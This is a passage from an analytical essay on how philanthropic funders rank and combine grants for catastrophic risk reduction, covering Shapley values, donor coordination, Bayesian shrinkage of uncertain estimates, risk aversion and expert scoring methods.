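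Ranking the projects and working down the list can also select the wrong set. In another of their examples, averting catastrophe 1 is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting catastrophes 2 and 3 is worth 37.5% each and costs 20% each. The score below divides the consumption left after paying the actual cost by what would be left after paying the most society would accept, so averting nothing scores 1.

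| Catastrophes averted | Most society would pay | Actual cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 47% | 1.39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 69% | 57% | 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 55% | 36% | 1.41 |

If a government can avert only one catastrophe, catastrophe 1 is the best choice. A government that started there would next avert catastrophe 2, find that also averting catastrophe 3 made things worse, and stop at 1.39. It would do better to avert only catastrophes 2 and 3, because averting that pair costs little more than averting catastrophe 1 alone and is worth more.

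Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to rough estimates for seven real hazards, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Averting each of the seven passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the best set to avert is smaller. If society moderately dislikes large losses, the set contains five hazards and leaves out climate change and earthquakes. If society strongly dislikes them, it contains four, including climate change, and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

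The results depend on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If a 1% rise in income does the same good at every income, as Open Philanthropy assumed for its health grants, the ordinary rule works: society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost. The rule also works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. A philanthropic funder's grants are tiny by that measure, so the interdependence between projects matters mainly to governments.

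But a philanthropic funder can pick the wrong set of projects simply because projects come in fixed sizes. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and produces 9 units of benefit, while B and C each cost $5 million and produce 7 units. A is the most cost-effective, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. B and C together produce 14 units, so choosing A is better only if the remaining $4 million can produce more than 5 units elsewhere.

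### Sharing the credit

When a project needs funding from both of two funders, each can truthfully claim that the project would not have happened without its funding. If the project is worth 15 units, each funder has a counterfactual impact of 15, and their impacts add up to 30.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the 15 units between them. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and records how much each adds on joining:

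**Shapley value of a party = the average of what it adds, over every order in which the parties could join**

When two funders are both necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 15. Each funder joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5, the average of 0 and 15.

An example with three funders shows how the method treats funders who can replace each other. Suppose the AI policy group needs $5 million for a campaign worth 12 units. A large funder offers $3 million, and two smaller funders, B and C, offer $2 million each. The campaign can go ahead if the large funder and either B or C contribute.

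| Order of joining | Who makes the campaign possible |
|---|---|
| Large funder, B, C | B |
| Large funder, C, B | C |
| B, large funder, C | Large funder |
| B, C, large funder | Large funder |
| C, large funder, B | Large funder |
| C, B, large funder | Large funder |

The large funder makes the difference in four of the six orders in which the three could join, so its Shapley value is 8 units, and B and C have 2 each. If all three give, the large funder's counterfactual impact is 12 units, and B and C each have none, because the campaign would still have succeeded if either B or C had withdrawn, but not if both had.

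Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. If two funders each halve the failure rate of a different layer in the earlier example, the risk falls by 0.75 points. Each funder's counterfactual impact, given what the other has done, is 0.25 points. The Shapley value averages the 0.5 points each would remove by acting first and the 0.25 by acting second, so each gets 0.375.

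NunoSempere's *Shapley values* (2019) argues that funders should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Suppose two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both are backing the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 and no reason to leave, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so maximising it would lead both to the better outcome.

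Double-counting can also make a programme look cheaper than it is. If saving a life takes four organisations that spend $5,000 each, every one of them can report saving a life for $5,000, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. Comparing reported costs is therefore especially misleading when one strategy needs four parties and another needs a hundred.

### Which number should guide a grant

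The answer in the example of Alice and Bob changes if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can then complete it, for a total of 15 units, or fund her own project, for a total of 10. Counterfactual impact correctly favors completing the joint project. Comparing her Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project with 10 for her own wrongly favors her own, unless she treats Bob's payment as a fixed part of the world. She is then the only party left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

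Davidmanheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, argues that funders rarely face decisions as settled as Bob's. The post's example is the three Western COVID-19 vaccines approved in late 2020. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. If a working vaccine were worth three times the cost of an attempt, a team that counted only the cases where it alone succeeded would expect a return of 0.375 times its cost. Every team would then stay out, even though a single attempt would have had an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

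Toby Crisford replied in the comments that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they may stay out for the same reason, each team's expected impact is higher. Teams that share a goal should talk and decide how many of them will try. In Crisford's example, success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 units with one or two attempts and 1 unit with three. After another commenter, Vasco Grilo, corrected the arithmetic, each of the three teams had a net Shapley value of a third of a unit. That is positive, so all three would go ahead, although the third attempt costs 2 units and adds only 1 unit of expected value. Grilo pointed out that a positive value only makes an attempt better than doing nothing, and the teams might have better uses for the money.

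Crisford's argument is stronger when a funder is choosing a grant. A funder wants the world to go as well as possible, so it should compare the expected results of its options, including how other funders will respond to each. The Shapley value is more useful for reporting achievements without double-counting and for showing a group of funders that they may all be backing the wrong joint project.

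Shapley values are also hard to calculate for real grants. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept them in principle for projects that need several contributors, but argue that they require far more information than donors to aid and development ever have. NunoSempere later wrote that measuring Shapley values for existential risk is "even more impossible" than running randomised trials, and suggested lowering an estimate roughly in proportion to the number of people or steps a project needs.

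The credit a funder gets also depends on who counts as a separate party. In an example from *Shapley values*, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the same government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each.

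### Funders who wait for one another

When two funders would each pay for the same project, each benefits if the other pays first. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns that the other plans to give, its best response is to spend its money elsewhere. Both therefore have reason to hide their plans and delay, and the charity may not get the money. GiveWell would prefer that they be honest and split the gap.

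A donor once told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had reduced its recommendations to account for this gift, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target midway between these two outcomes, at $6.8 million, so that donors would not regret sharing their plans.

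The problem is harder when one funder faces thousands of donors and can't negotiate with them. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the group considered three policies for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz:

- **Funging:** Good Ventures waits and fills whatever gap remains. The charities get all they need, but a small donor's gift only saves Good Ventures money.
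- **Matching:** Good Ventures adds a dollar for each dollar from other donors. This encourages them to give, but lets them decide how much the foundation spends and where.
- **Splitting:** Good Ventures pays a fixed share whatever the others do. Their gifts still increase the charity's income, but part of the gap may stay open.

GiveWell chose splitting, recommending that Good Ventures fully fund the most valuable gaps, worth $24.9 million, and cover half of the total for a wider group of good opportunities, which brought the recommendation to about $44.4 million. GiveWell worried that individual giving would not grow if the foundation paid for everything. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that this treated small donors as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative, and that half was too low a share for a foundation so much larger than them. *Annual 'splitting'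 of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out that the policies overlap when gaps carry over from year to year, because a small donor's gift now can reduce what the large funder pays later. In 2016 Good Ventures dropped the approach and began setting a budget for these charities based on its total giving and priorities.

Funders can also depend on one another's judgment. A small fund might support only projects that look better than the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, since it could otherwise donate to that fund. NunoSempere considered this bar for existential risk and mostly rejected it, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund spent only about an hour on each grant. Also, if two funds each treat the other's support as evidence that a project is good, both may fund a project that neither has examined closely.

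Cost-sharing on the Lightcone Commons platform should reduce the incentive to wait. But the platform's funders also share evaluators, so one evaluator's mistake can affect several funders at once.

### Building a portfolio

Each additional dollar spent on a strategy usually achieves less than the last, so a funder should back the top-ranked strategy only until the next dollar would achieve as much in another (the principle of equal marginal returns). These returns depend on how much all funders together are spending on each strategy, so the best portfolio for a small funder may be very different from the best portfolio for the field.

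Suppose donors already spend $140 million a year on AI policy and $10 million on protective equipment. Suppose also that each doubling of spending produces a fixed benefit, which is ten times as large for AI policy as for equipment. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the benefit of a doubling divided by current spending, so the next dollar is worth 40% more for equipment than for AI policy (1/10 compared with 10/140). It is worth the same for both when spending on AI policy is ten times spending on equipment.

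A funder with $5 million should then give about $4.1 million to equipment and $0.9 million to AI policy. A funder with $100 million should give about $13 million to equipment and $87 million to AI policy. But if ten funders with $5 million each follow this reasoning without consulting one another, they will give equipment $41 million, when the best use of their combined $50 million would give it about $8 million. They need to know one another's plans as well as the current totals. (Funders may also spread money because they disagree about values or facts, which the next section covers.)

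Spreading money across projects is a mistake when each achieves little until it reaches a certain size. Côté and Steuwer describe two farmers moving a rock that neither can lift alone. Someone who measured the first farmer's work by itself would see no result and never hire the second. They argue that campaigns to change institutions or social norms can work the same way. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it. If a policy group needs $5 million to get its bill through the legislature, giving $2.5 million each to two such groups may produce no laws unless other funders supply the rest.

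Some grants are also worth more when made together. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects. Separately, a policy group is worth 6 units, a new safety organisation 3 and a fellowship 2. A funder who ranks them individually would choose the policy group and the safety organisation, for a total of 9 units. But if the safety organisation would hire the fellowship's graduates, funding it and the fellowship together might be worth 10 units.

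A funder can't check every combination of projects, because ten projects can be combined in 1,024 ways and thirty in more than a billion. But the funder can rank most grants individually and compare sets only where it expects a strong interaction, such as between two defences against the same pathogen, or between a training programme and the organisations that would employ its graduates.

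## Correcting for weak evidence and disputed assumptions

A funder who estimates the value of many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to get less value than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, because a project is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

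In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment would be 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with a hundred. Errors about catastrophic risk are better measured in powers of ten. If a funder's estimates for ten equally good projects are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best-looking project will typically appear about 35 times as good as it is. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms.

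The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse biases the estimate for the chosen project, but the choice may still be right. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the project with the highest estimate is the best bet. But if some projects have much less reliable estimates than others, those estimates are more likely to be far too high, and the funder will pick those projects too often.

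### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

The standard correction is Bayesian shrinkage. The funder starts with a prior, which is what it would have expected of a project before estimating its value, and moves the estimate towards it. Less reliable estimates move further. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

**Adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)**

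The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a funder measures cost-effectiveness in powers of ten (a log10 scale), so that 0 is a typical project, 1 is ten times as good and 3 is a thousand times as good. Its prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it expects about two-thirds of projects to be between one-tenth and ten times as good as the typical one. With this prior, the formula reduces to the estimate divided by (1 + error variance).

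A speculative project has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, so it shrinks to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, or about 4 times as good as a typical project. A better-studied project has an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5, so it shrinks to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, or about 6 times as good. Before the adjustment the speculative project looked a hundred times better than the better-studied one, and now it looks slightly worse.

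If four independent estimates all came out at 3, their combined error would fall from 2 to 1 and the adjusted figure would rise to 1.5, or about 32 times as good as typical. Four estimates that all relied on the same guess would not have this effect.

### Karnofsky's argument and a reply

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, argued for this kind of adjustment. He was criticising donors who multiply rough guesses together and rank charities by the result. That method would rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky thought the method also gave charities a reason to be secretive, since donors would not penalise them for vague evidence. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

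Some donors try to be cautious by cutting a rough estimate to 10% or 1% of its value. Karnofsky objected that the right discount depends on how extreme and how uncertain the claim is. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a linear scale, and a claim of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). Above 1, larger claims therefore have smaller adjusted values. A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

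Karnofsky didn't recommend putting numbers into the formula for real charities, because people can't agree on which past projects should supply the prior. He preferred to look for several unrelated lines of evidence and state his remaining intuitions openly.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that the argument works against existential risk projects only if the prior nearly rules them out in advance. Under the normal prior in Karnofsky's example, a project ten standard deviations above the average is more than 10²¹ times less likely than an average one. The essay quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. A donor with a normal prior would have dismissed such a difference as practically impossible.

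The essay then addresses how unreliable an estimate would have to be before a donor should prefer international aid. It compares an early estimate that research on AI risk saved about eight living people per dollar in expectation with aid that saves a life for $1,000. Assuming the estimate is either right or worthless, aid is the better choice only if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

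That margin depends on a very optimistic estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. One basis point of extinction risk for 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, so the estimate implies a cost of $100,000 per basis point. Buhl and NunoSempere both later calculated a median of $27 million, or about $34 per life saved. At that cost, aid is more cost-effective if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 30 chance of being right. A careful funder could have that much doubt about an estimate that depends on a long series of guesses.

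Karnofsky answered that he thought the adjustment defeats the case for a charity when that case rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit and includes no strong argument that the charity can make an impact. He had never thought it defeats the case for existential risk work in general.

A funder can also adjust too much. According to the reply to Karnofsky, an estimator may already have lowered numbers that looked too good, in which case shrinking the result applies the same scepticism twice. Buhl, for instance, had already raised the expected cost of the protective suit after looking at comparable projects.

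### How the prior decides the result

The reversal in the example depends on how much the funder thinks projects really differ. With a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the estimate for the speculative project shrinks only to 1.5 and the estimate for the better-studied one to 0.94, so the speculative project still ranks first. The order changes at a standard deviation of about 1.3.

David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, made a similar point using a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100. Barry assumed this figure applied to a charity in the top 5% of those working on the disease. If cost-effectiveness varied by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of those charities, a typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If it varied by only a factor of 10, a typical one would save a life for about $260. Barry based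 both spreads on what different donors seemed to believe, not on data.

A funder could get a rough prior from its own records by having two people independently estimate the cost-effectiveness of the same grants. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and the differences between the two evaluators have a standard deviation of 1.4, the error in each estimate is about 1 (1.4 ÷ √2). That leaves a real spread of about 1.1 (the square root of 1.5² − 1²). This method doesn't detect errors the evaluators share, so the real spread is probably smaller.

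### Medians, means and cost per basis point

The adjusted figures of 0.6 and 0.8 are medians, so each project is as likely to be better than its figure as worse. A funder who wants to maximize expected benefit needs the mean. The mean is higher when the uncertainty is measured in powers of ten, because turning out ten times better than the median adds much more benefit than turning out ten times worse takes away.

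After the adjustment, the speculative project is still more uncertain than the better-studied one, with a standard deviation of 0.89 compared with 0.45. Its mean cost-effectiveness is therefore about 33 times that of a typical project, compared with 11 times for the better-studied project. The speculative project has the higher expected value despite its lower median, although Karnofsky had suggested that his conclusions would carry over to a log scale. The table shows the median and expected value under three priors, as multiples of a typical project.

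| Prior standard deviation | Speculative: median | Better-studied: median | Speculative: mean | Better-studied: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 33 | 11 |
| 2 | 32 | 8.7 | 6,300 | 16 |

In the last row, the speculative project's mean is higher than its original estimate of 1,000. Most of that mean comes from a small chance that the project is far better than anyone estimated, so the funder should check whether such a result is possible. For example, at $1.8 million per basis point, the low end of NunoSempere's range for AI safety, $1 billion of grants would remove about 556 basis points of risk. A funder who believes the total risk is 5%, or 500 basis points, can rule out that cost per basis point for $1 billion of spending and cut off the tail of the distribution accordingly.

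Averaging costs is also risky when estimates are skewed. Suppose the true cost is equally likely to be at either end of NunoSempere's range, $1.8 million or $1.25 billion per basis point. The average cost is $626 million. But a $10 million grant would remove 5.56 basis points of risk in the first case and 0.008 in the second, for an average of 2.78, or $3.6 million per basis point. Averaging the risk removed is the correct method for a funder with a fixed budget, because it gives the reduction expected from that money. If the project might achieve nothing, the average cost per basis point is infinite and therefore useless.

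### Disputed probabilities, timing and future people

Some inputs are likely to stay disputed however carefully a funder estimates them. In the earlier comparison of the AI policy group with pandemic equipment, the ranking reversed when the assumed existential risk from AI rose from 5% to 20%, and the two options were equally cost-effective at 12.5%. Because the policy group's effect is proportional to the risk, a funder torn between several figures can use their weighted average and only needs to decide whether it is above or below 12.5%.

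Timing is harder to correct for because it is tied to the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the decisive period for AI comes before a fellowship's graduates can contribute, and that the risk would be 20% in that case and 5% otherwise. The early scenario then contributes 8 percentage points of risk (40% × 20%) and the later one 3 (60% × 5%), so the graduates arrive in time to address only 27% of the total risk (3 of 11 points). Discounting the fellowship's value by just the 40% chance that they arrive too late would therefore overstate it.

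The weight a funder gives to future people matters most when comparing risk reduction with other causes, such as health. If only people alive today count, reducing risk by one basis point is worth 800,000 lives. If distant generations count equally, it may be worth many thousands of times more, and almost any plausible risk project beats any health project. A funder who averages the two views ends up close to the second, because the values under that view are so much larger.

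### Dividing money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy responded to this problem by dividing its money among several sets of assumptions, an approach called worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) gave the example that anyone who considers a chicken even 1% to 10% as important as a human may conclude that farm animal welfare outweighs every other cause, while people who give chickens almost no weight will disagree completely.

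Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and one that includes animals. The funder divides its money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall, without converting their benefits into a common unit.

Coefficient Giving's main reason is philosophical. It doubts that any neutral scale exists for comparing, say, a duty to people alive today with the welfare of everyone who may ever live. Its practical reasons are that returns diminish within a worldview as they do within a strategy, and that working in several fields makes it easier to change course later. Berger has also cited the optimizer's curse, which means that a funder that puts all its money into the cause with the highest estimate may be choosing the estimate with the largest error.

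Coefficient Giving also acknowledges the case against diversifying. Investors spread their money partly to avoid bankruptcy, but a philanthropist whose grants all fail has merely done no good, so philanthropists have a reason to accept more risk for a higher expected benefit. The funder accepts that dividing its money will prevent it from maximising impact by any single standard.

NunoSempere raised a different objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). If each worldview gets a fixed budget every year, the funder will sometimes miss changes that would be better by the standards of both worldviews. In an invented example, the last $10 million would save 2,000 lives in health or remove 0.2 basis points of risk this year, and would save 1,000 lives or remove 0.4 basis points next year. If the funder moves $10 million from risk to health this year and the same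 amount from health to risk next year, it saves 1,000 more lives and removes 0.2 more basis points of risk over the two years.

The funder could make trades between its worldviews, or set one exchange rate between lives and basis points. NunoSempere preferred to estimate relative values directly and thought this would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions, but also described such estimates as very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had considered a looser rule, under which it would forgo a modest, ordinary benefit by one worldview's standards if it could gain an unusually large one by another's. That rule would allow the funder to make the biggest trades it would otherwise miss, without needing an exact rate.

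Diversification also leaves much of this comparison unresolved. It helps a funder decide how much money goes to catastrophic risk, but the AI policy group, the equipment and the fellowship all compete for that budget. To choose among them this way, the funder would have to divide the risk budget again, for example between the view that powerful AI will arrive soon and the view that it will arrive later. Rethink Priorities uses a more formal version of diversification to allocate its Cross-Cause Fund, with worldviews that also differ in their attitudes to risk.

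### Attitudes to risk

A funder that maximises expected benefit is risk-neutral, so it values a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people as much as saving ten for certain. In 2023 Rethink Priorities studied how the case for existential risk work changes if a funder is not risk-neutral. It modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each, and counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It compared these projects with animal welfare work and with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets.

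Under risk neutrality, a project had to remove more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or cost at most $667 million per basis point, to be ten times as cost-effective as the nets. Four of the projects appear below, with letters added for reference.

| Option | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | If it has any effect, chance that it raises the risk | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
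| Project A | 0.2 | 45% | 13 |
| Project B | 1.5 | 45% | 200 |
| Project C | 1.6 | 10% | 188 |
| Project D | 7.2 | 10% | 844 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | – | – | 73 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight on hens | – | – | 1,132 |

Projects B and C are worth almost the same to a risk-neutral funder. But if the funder is even slightly averse to its own money doing nothing or causing harm, project B becomes worse than doing nothing, because it has such a high chance of backfiring. Project C remains better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion, although a low level already brings most projects like it to within ten times the value of the nets.

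A funder might instead care about how much their funding changes the probability of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. Projects C and D then keep much more of their value. At the higher level of aversion that Rethink Priorities tested, project D still beats the nets but project C does not. Project B remains better than nothing under this attitude. Project A, which also has an 80% chance of no effect, can have a negative value.

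Finally, a funder may be averse to terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them. This favours existential risk projects, because they make the worst outcome less likely. Two risk-averse funders can therefore rank nets and existential risk projects in opposite orders.

Caring about how much difference one makes oneself is hard to defend if the aim is to help others. If 10,000 funders each save one person for certain instead of taking an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000, they save 10,000 people in total, when they could have expected to save about 100,000. Existential risk complicates the argument, because all the funders are betting on the same few events and their results do not average out. Even then, survival matters just as much to the people at risk whichever funder is responsible.

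The study's estimates of cost-effectiveness were lower than some described earlier. The $27 million medians for the protective suit and AI safety research correspond to 37 basis points per billion dollars. Among the projects that Rethink Priorities considered at all possible, the highest expected reduction was 7.2 basis points per billion. A funder who trusts the study should regard those medians as at least about five times too optimistic.

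### How much future a basis point protects

Rethink Priorities left the distant future out of this study partly because its value is so disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of existential risk reduction greatly overestimate that value. According to a summary of his working paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, the usual models leave out important factors and inflate the value by many orders of magnitude.

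One of those factors is the risk in later centuries. Suppose that extinction has the same probability, r, in every century, and that every century humanity survives is equally valuable. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries, including this one. If the risk is 20% per century, that is five centuries, so removing one basis point of this century's risk is worth 0.0005 of a century. If the risk is 0.1%, it is 1,000 centuries, and removing a basis point is worth 200 times as much. The higher people think the risk is, the less they should therefore value removing a basis point of it. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century (r × 1/r), whatever the risk is.

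Thorstad also distinguishes the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over a very long period. For humanity to have even a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another 100 million years, the average risk would have to be below about 0.001% per century. A project that makes the next few decades safer would not bring the average down that far. His third criticism is that the models assume very large future populations.

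Many advocates believe that the risk is high now but will soon become very low, for example because advanced AI or settlements on other planets will protect humanity. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. The hypothesis greatly increases the estimated value of reducing risk now. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in every later one, surviving this century adds an expected 100,000 centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one basis point adds ten.

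The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, in a passage quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism. If the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, the basis point in this example is still worth at least 0.1 centuries, 200 times its value without the hypothesis. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He argues that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that its defenders have not given enough evidence for it.

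Thorstad grants that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. That requires a much larger future than in the example, where such a chance would add only 2% to the value of a basis point. He combines several objections that each lower the estimated value by a few orders of magnitude. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* responds that future technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so a great deal could be at stake even if humanity never becomes safe.

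The main lesson of Thorstad's argument for funders is to ask how long a project's effect on risk lasts. If the risk is 20% per century, lowering it to 19% this century adds 0.05 expected centuries of survival. Lowering it to 19% in every century adds about 0.26, more than five times as much. An institution that keeps AI or biotechnology safer for generations could therefore be worth much more than a stockpile with the same immediate effect, though it is much harder to predict whether an institution will last.

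### When a grant may help or harm

A log scale can't represent negative values, so the shrinkage example above assumed that every project does at least some good. Shulman suggested handling harm by estimating the direction of a project's effect separately from its size. In the simplest version, help and harm are equally large, so the expected value is the size of the effect multiplied by the difference between the chance of helping and the chance of harming. A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of harming keeps 20% of its apparent value. If the chance of helping is 55%, it keeps only 10%, so a small change in the estimated chance of helping can matter as much as a doubling of the estimated size.

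Suppose pandemic equipment has a 95% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equally large harm, so its expected value is 90% of what it would be if it were certain to help. An AI safety project with five times the effect, whether good or bad, would need at least a 59% chance of helping to be as good.

That chance is disputed because AI safety work may have sped up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe. The objection Bergal faced over recruitment, and her reply that the world would otherwise be less prepared, apply to AI safety work as a whole. NunoSempere adds that early safety advocates helped create AI companies whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators.

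NunoSempere considers three ways a funder can respond to the risk that its grants do harm. It can fund only work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It can accept that some grants will be harmful and subtract that harm from the expected value. Or it can decide that the damage is already done, because AI now gets so much attention that safety advocates adding a little more hardly matters.

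The last argument is persuasive about attention, so a funder should not judge a new grant by the harm early advocates may have done. But it doesn't address Dickens's concern that safety research makes AI products easier to sell, which could apply to work done today. That concern extends to interpretability, since a company that understands its models better may also be able to make them more capable. A grantmaker could ask who would use the results first and whether those people would use them to release a stronger model sooner. The grantee's own account of these effects is a poor guide, because applicants have a strong incentive to emphasize the benefits.

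Spreading money among ten AI safety research groups doesn't protect a funder from this uncertainty, because if safety research does harm by speeding up AI, all ten grants may be harmful. Also funding the policy group or the pandemic equipment gives more protection, because outside testing might slow the release of dangerous models, and respirators work equally well however fast AI develops.

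## Ranking grants by judgment when no unit is shared

Even after correcting its estimates, a funder may not trust them enough to rank the AI policy group, the pandemic equipment and the fellowship by cost per basis point. Many funders instead ask people who know the field how good each project is, and turn the answers into a ranking or directly into grant sizes.

### Scores and rubrics

The ARM Fund averages its managers' scores, which range from -5 to +5, and the Long-Term Future Fund did the same. Each manager gives an application a single score covering the team, the plan and the possible harm, and the fund ranks applications by their average scores.

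The list doesn't show how much better one application is than another. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) thought that the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even though all of them were good enough to fund. On the ARM Fund's scale, the highest possible score is 5 and the passing score is 2.5. If the fund's grants vary as much as Zabel thought hers did, a 5 must represent far more than twice the value of a 2.5.

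Averaging managers' scores can undervalue a promising project. Suppose each extra point means three times the value. A project that two managers both score at 3 is worth 27 units (3³). A project that one manager scores at 5 and the other at 1 has the same average score. But if each manager is equally likely to be right, it is worth 123 units, the average of 243 (3⁵) and 3 (3¹). In one choice experiment, biomedical researchers preferred to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, though less strongly when money was tight.

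A rubric divides the judgment into criteria and fixes in advance how many points each can earn. In some American counties, for example, a project that rehoused homeless people could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be scored by counting. Applicants knew what the judges wanted, and a judge could favour a weak project only by misstating how well it met the criteria.

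Rubrics usually add points, but the steps in a theory of change multiply. Suppose a project can earn up to five points each for its team, its plan, the chance that anyone adopts the work, and the effect if they do. A project that scores 5, 5, 0 and 5 gets 15 points and beats one that scores 3 on everything and gets 12, even though nobody will use the first project's work. A funder can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. The weights are harder to get right, because choosing how many points to give for a law and how many for a trained researcher means deciding how many trained researchers a law is worth.

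### Comparing grants in pairs

In pairwise comparison, people estimate how many times as valuable one grant is as another. An evaluator then links these estimates into chains. If three chains imply that one grant is 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as another, the geometric mean of the three figures gives a ratio of about 31.

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this with six researchers and nine grants. Most participants estimated the value of each grant twice. They first compared grants in pairs. Then they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. They gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. In many cases, a person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

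Sempere had found similar problems in an earlier experiment, in which six researchers compared 15 pieces of research. One participant's answers to a chain of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but when comparing the two directly, the same person said 33 times. At least one of those answers is wrong by a factor of about 3.5 or more. Another participant, who was trying hard to be consistent, still gave answers that implied ratios of both 10 and 50,000 for the same pair. The participants also disagreed about how much research varies in value. One rated the best document about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, and another rated it about four trillion times as valuable.

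Most participants in the gron grants experiment then discussed their estimates for an hour and revised them, after which their ranges mostly overlapped. Many attributed most of the total value to a single grant and considered several others close to worthless. They may have agreed because they had learned the same facts, or because they deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests having another group value the same grants independently to see whether it reaches similar answers.

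The exercise took 20 to 40 person-hours, or roughly three to five per grant. Sempere considered it suitable for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but recommended writing out the theory of change for important decisions.

### Exchange rates from a survey

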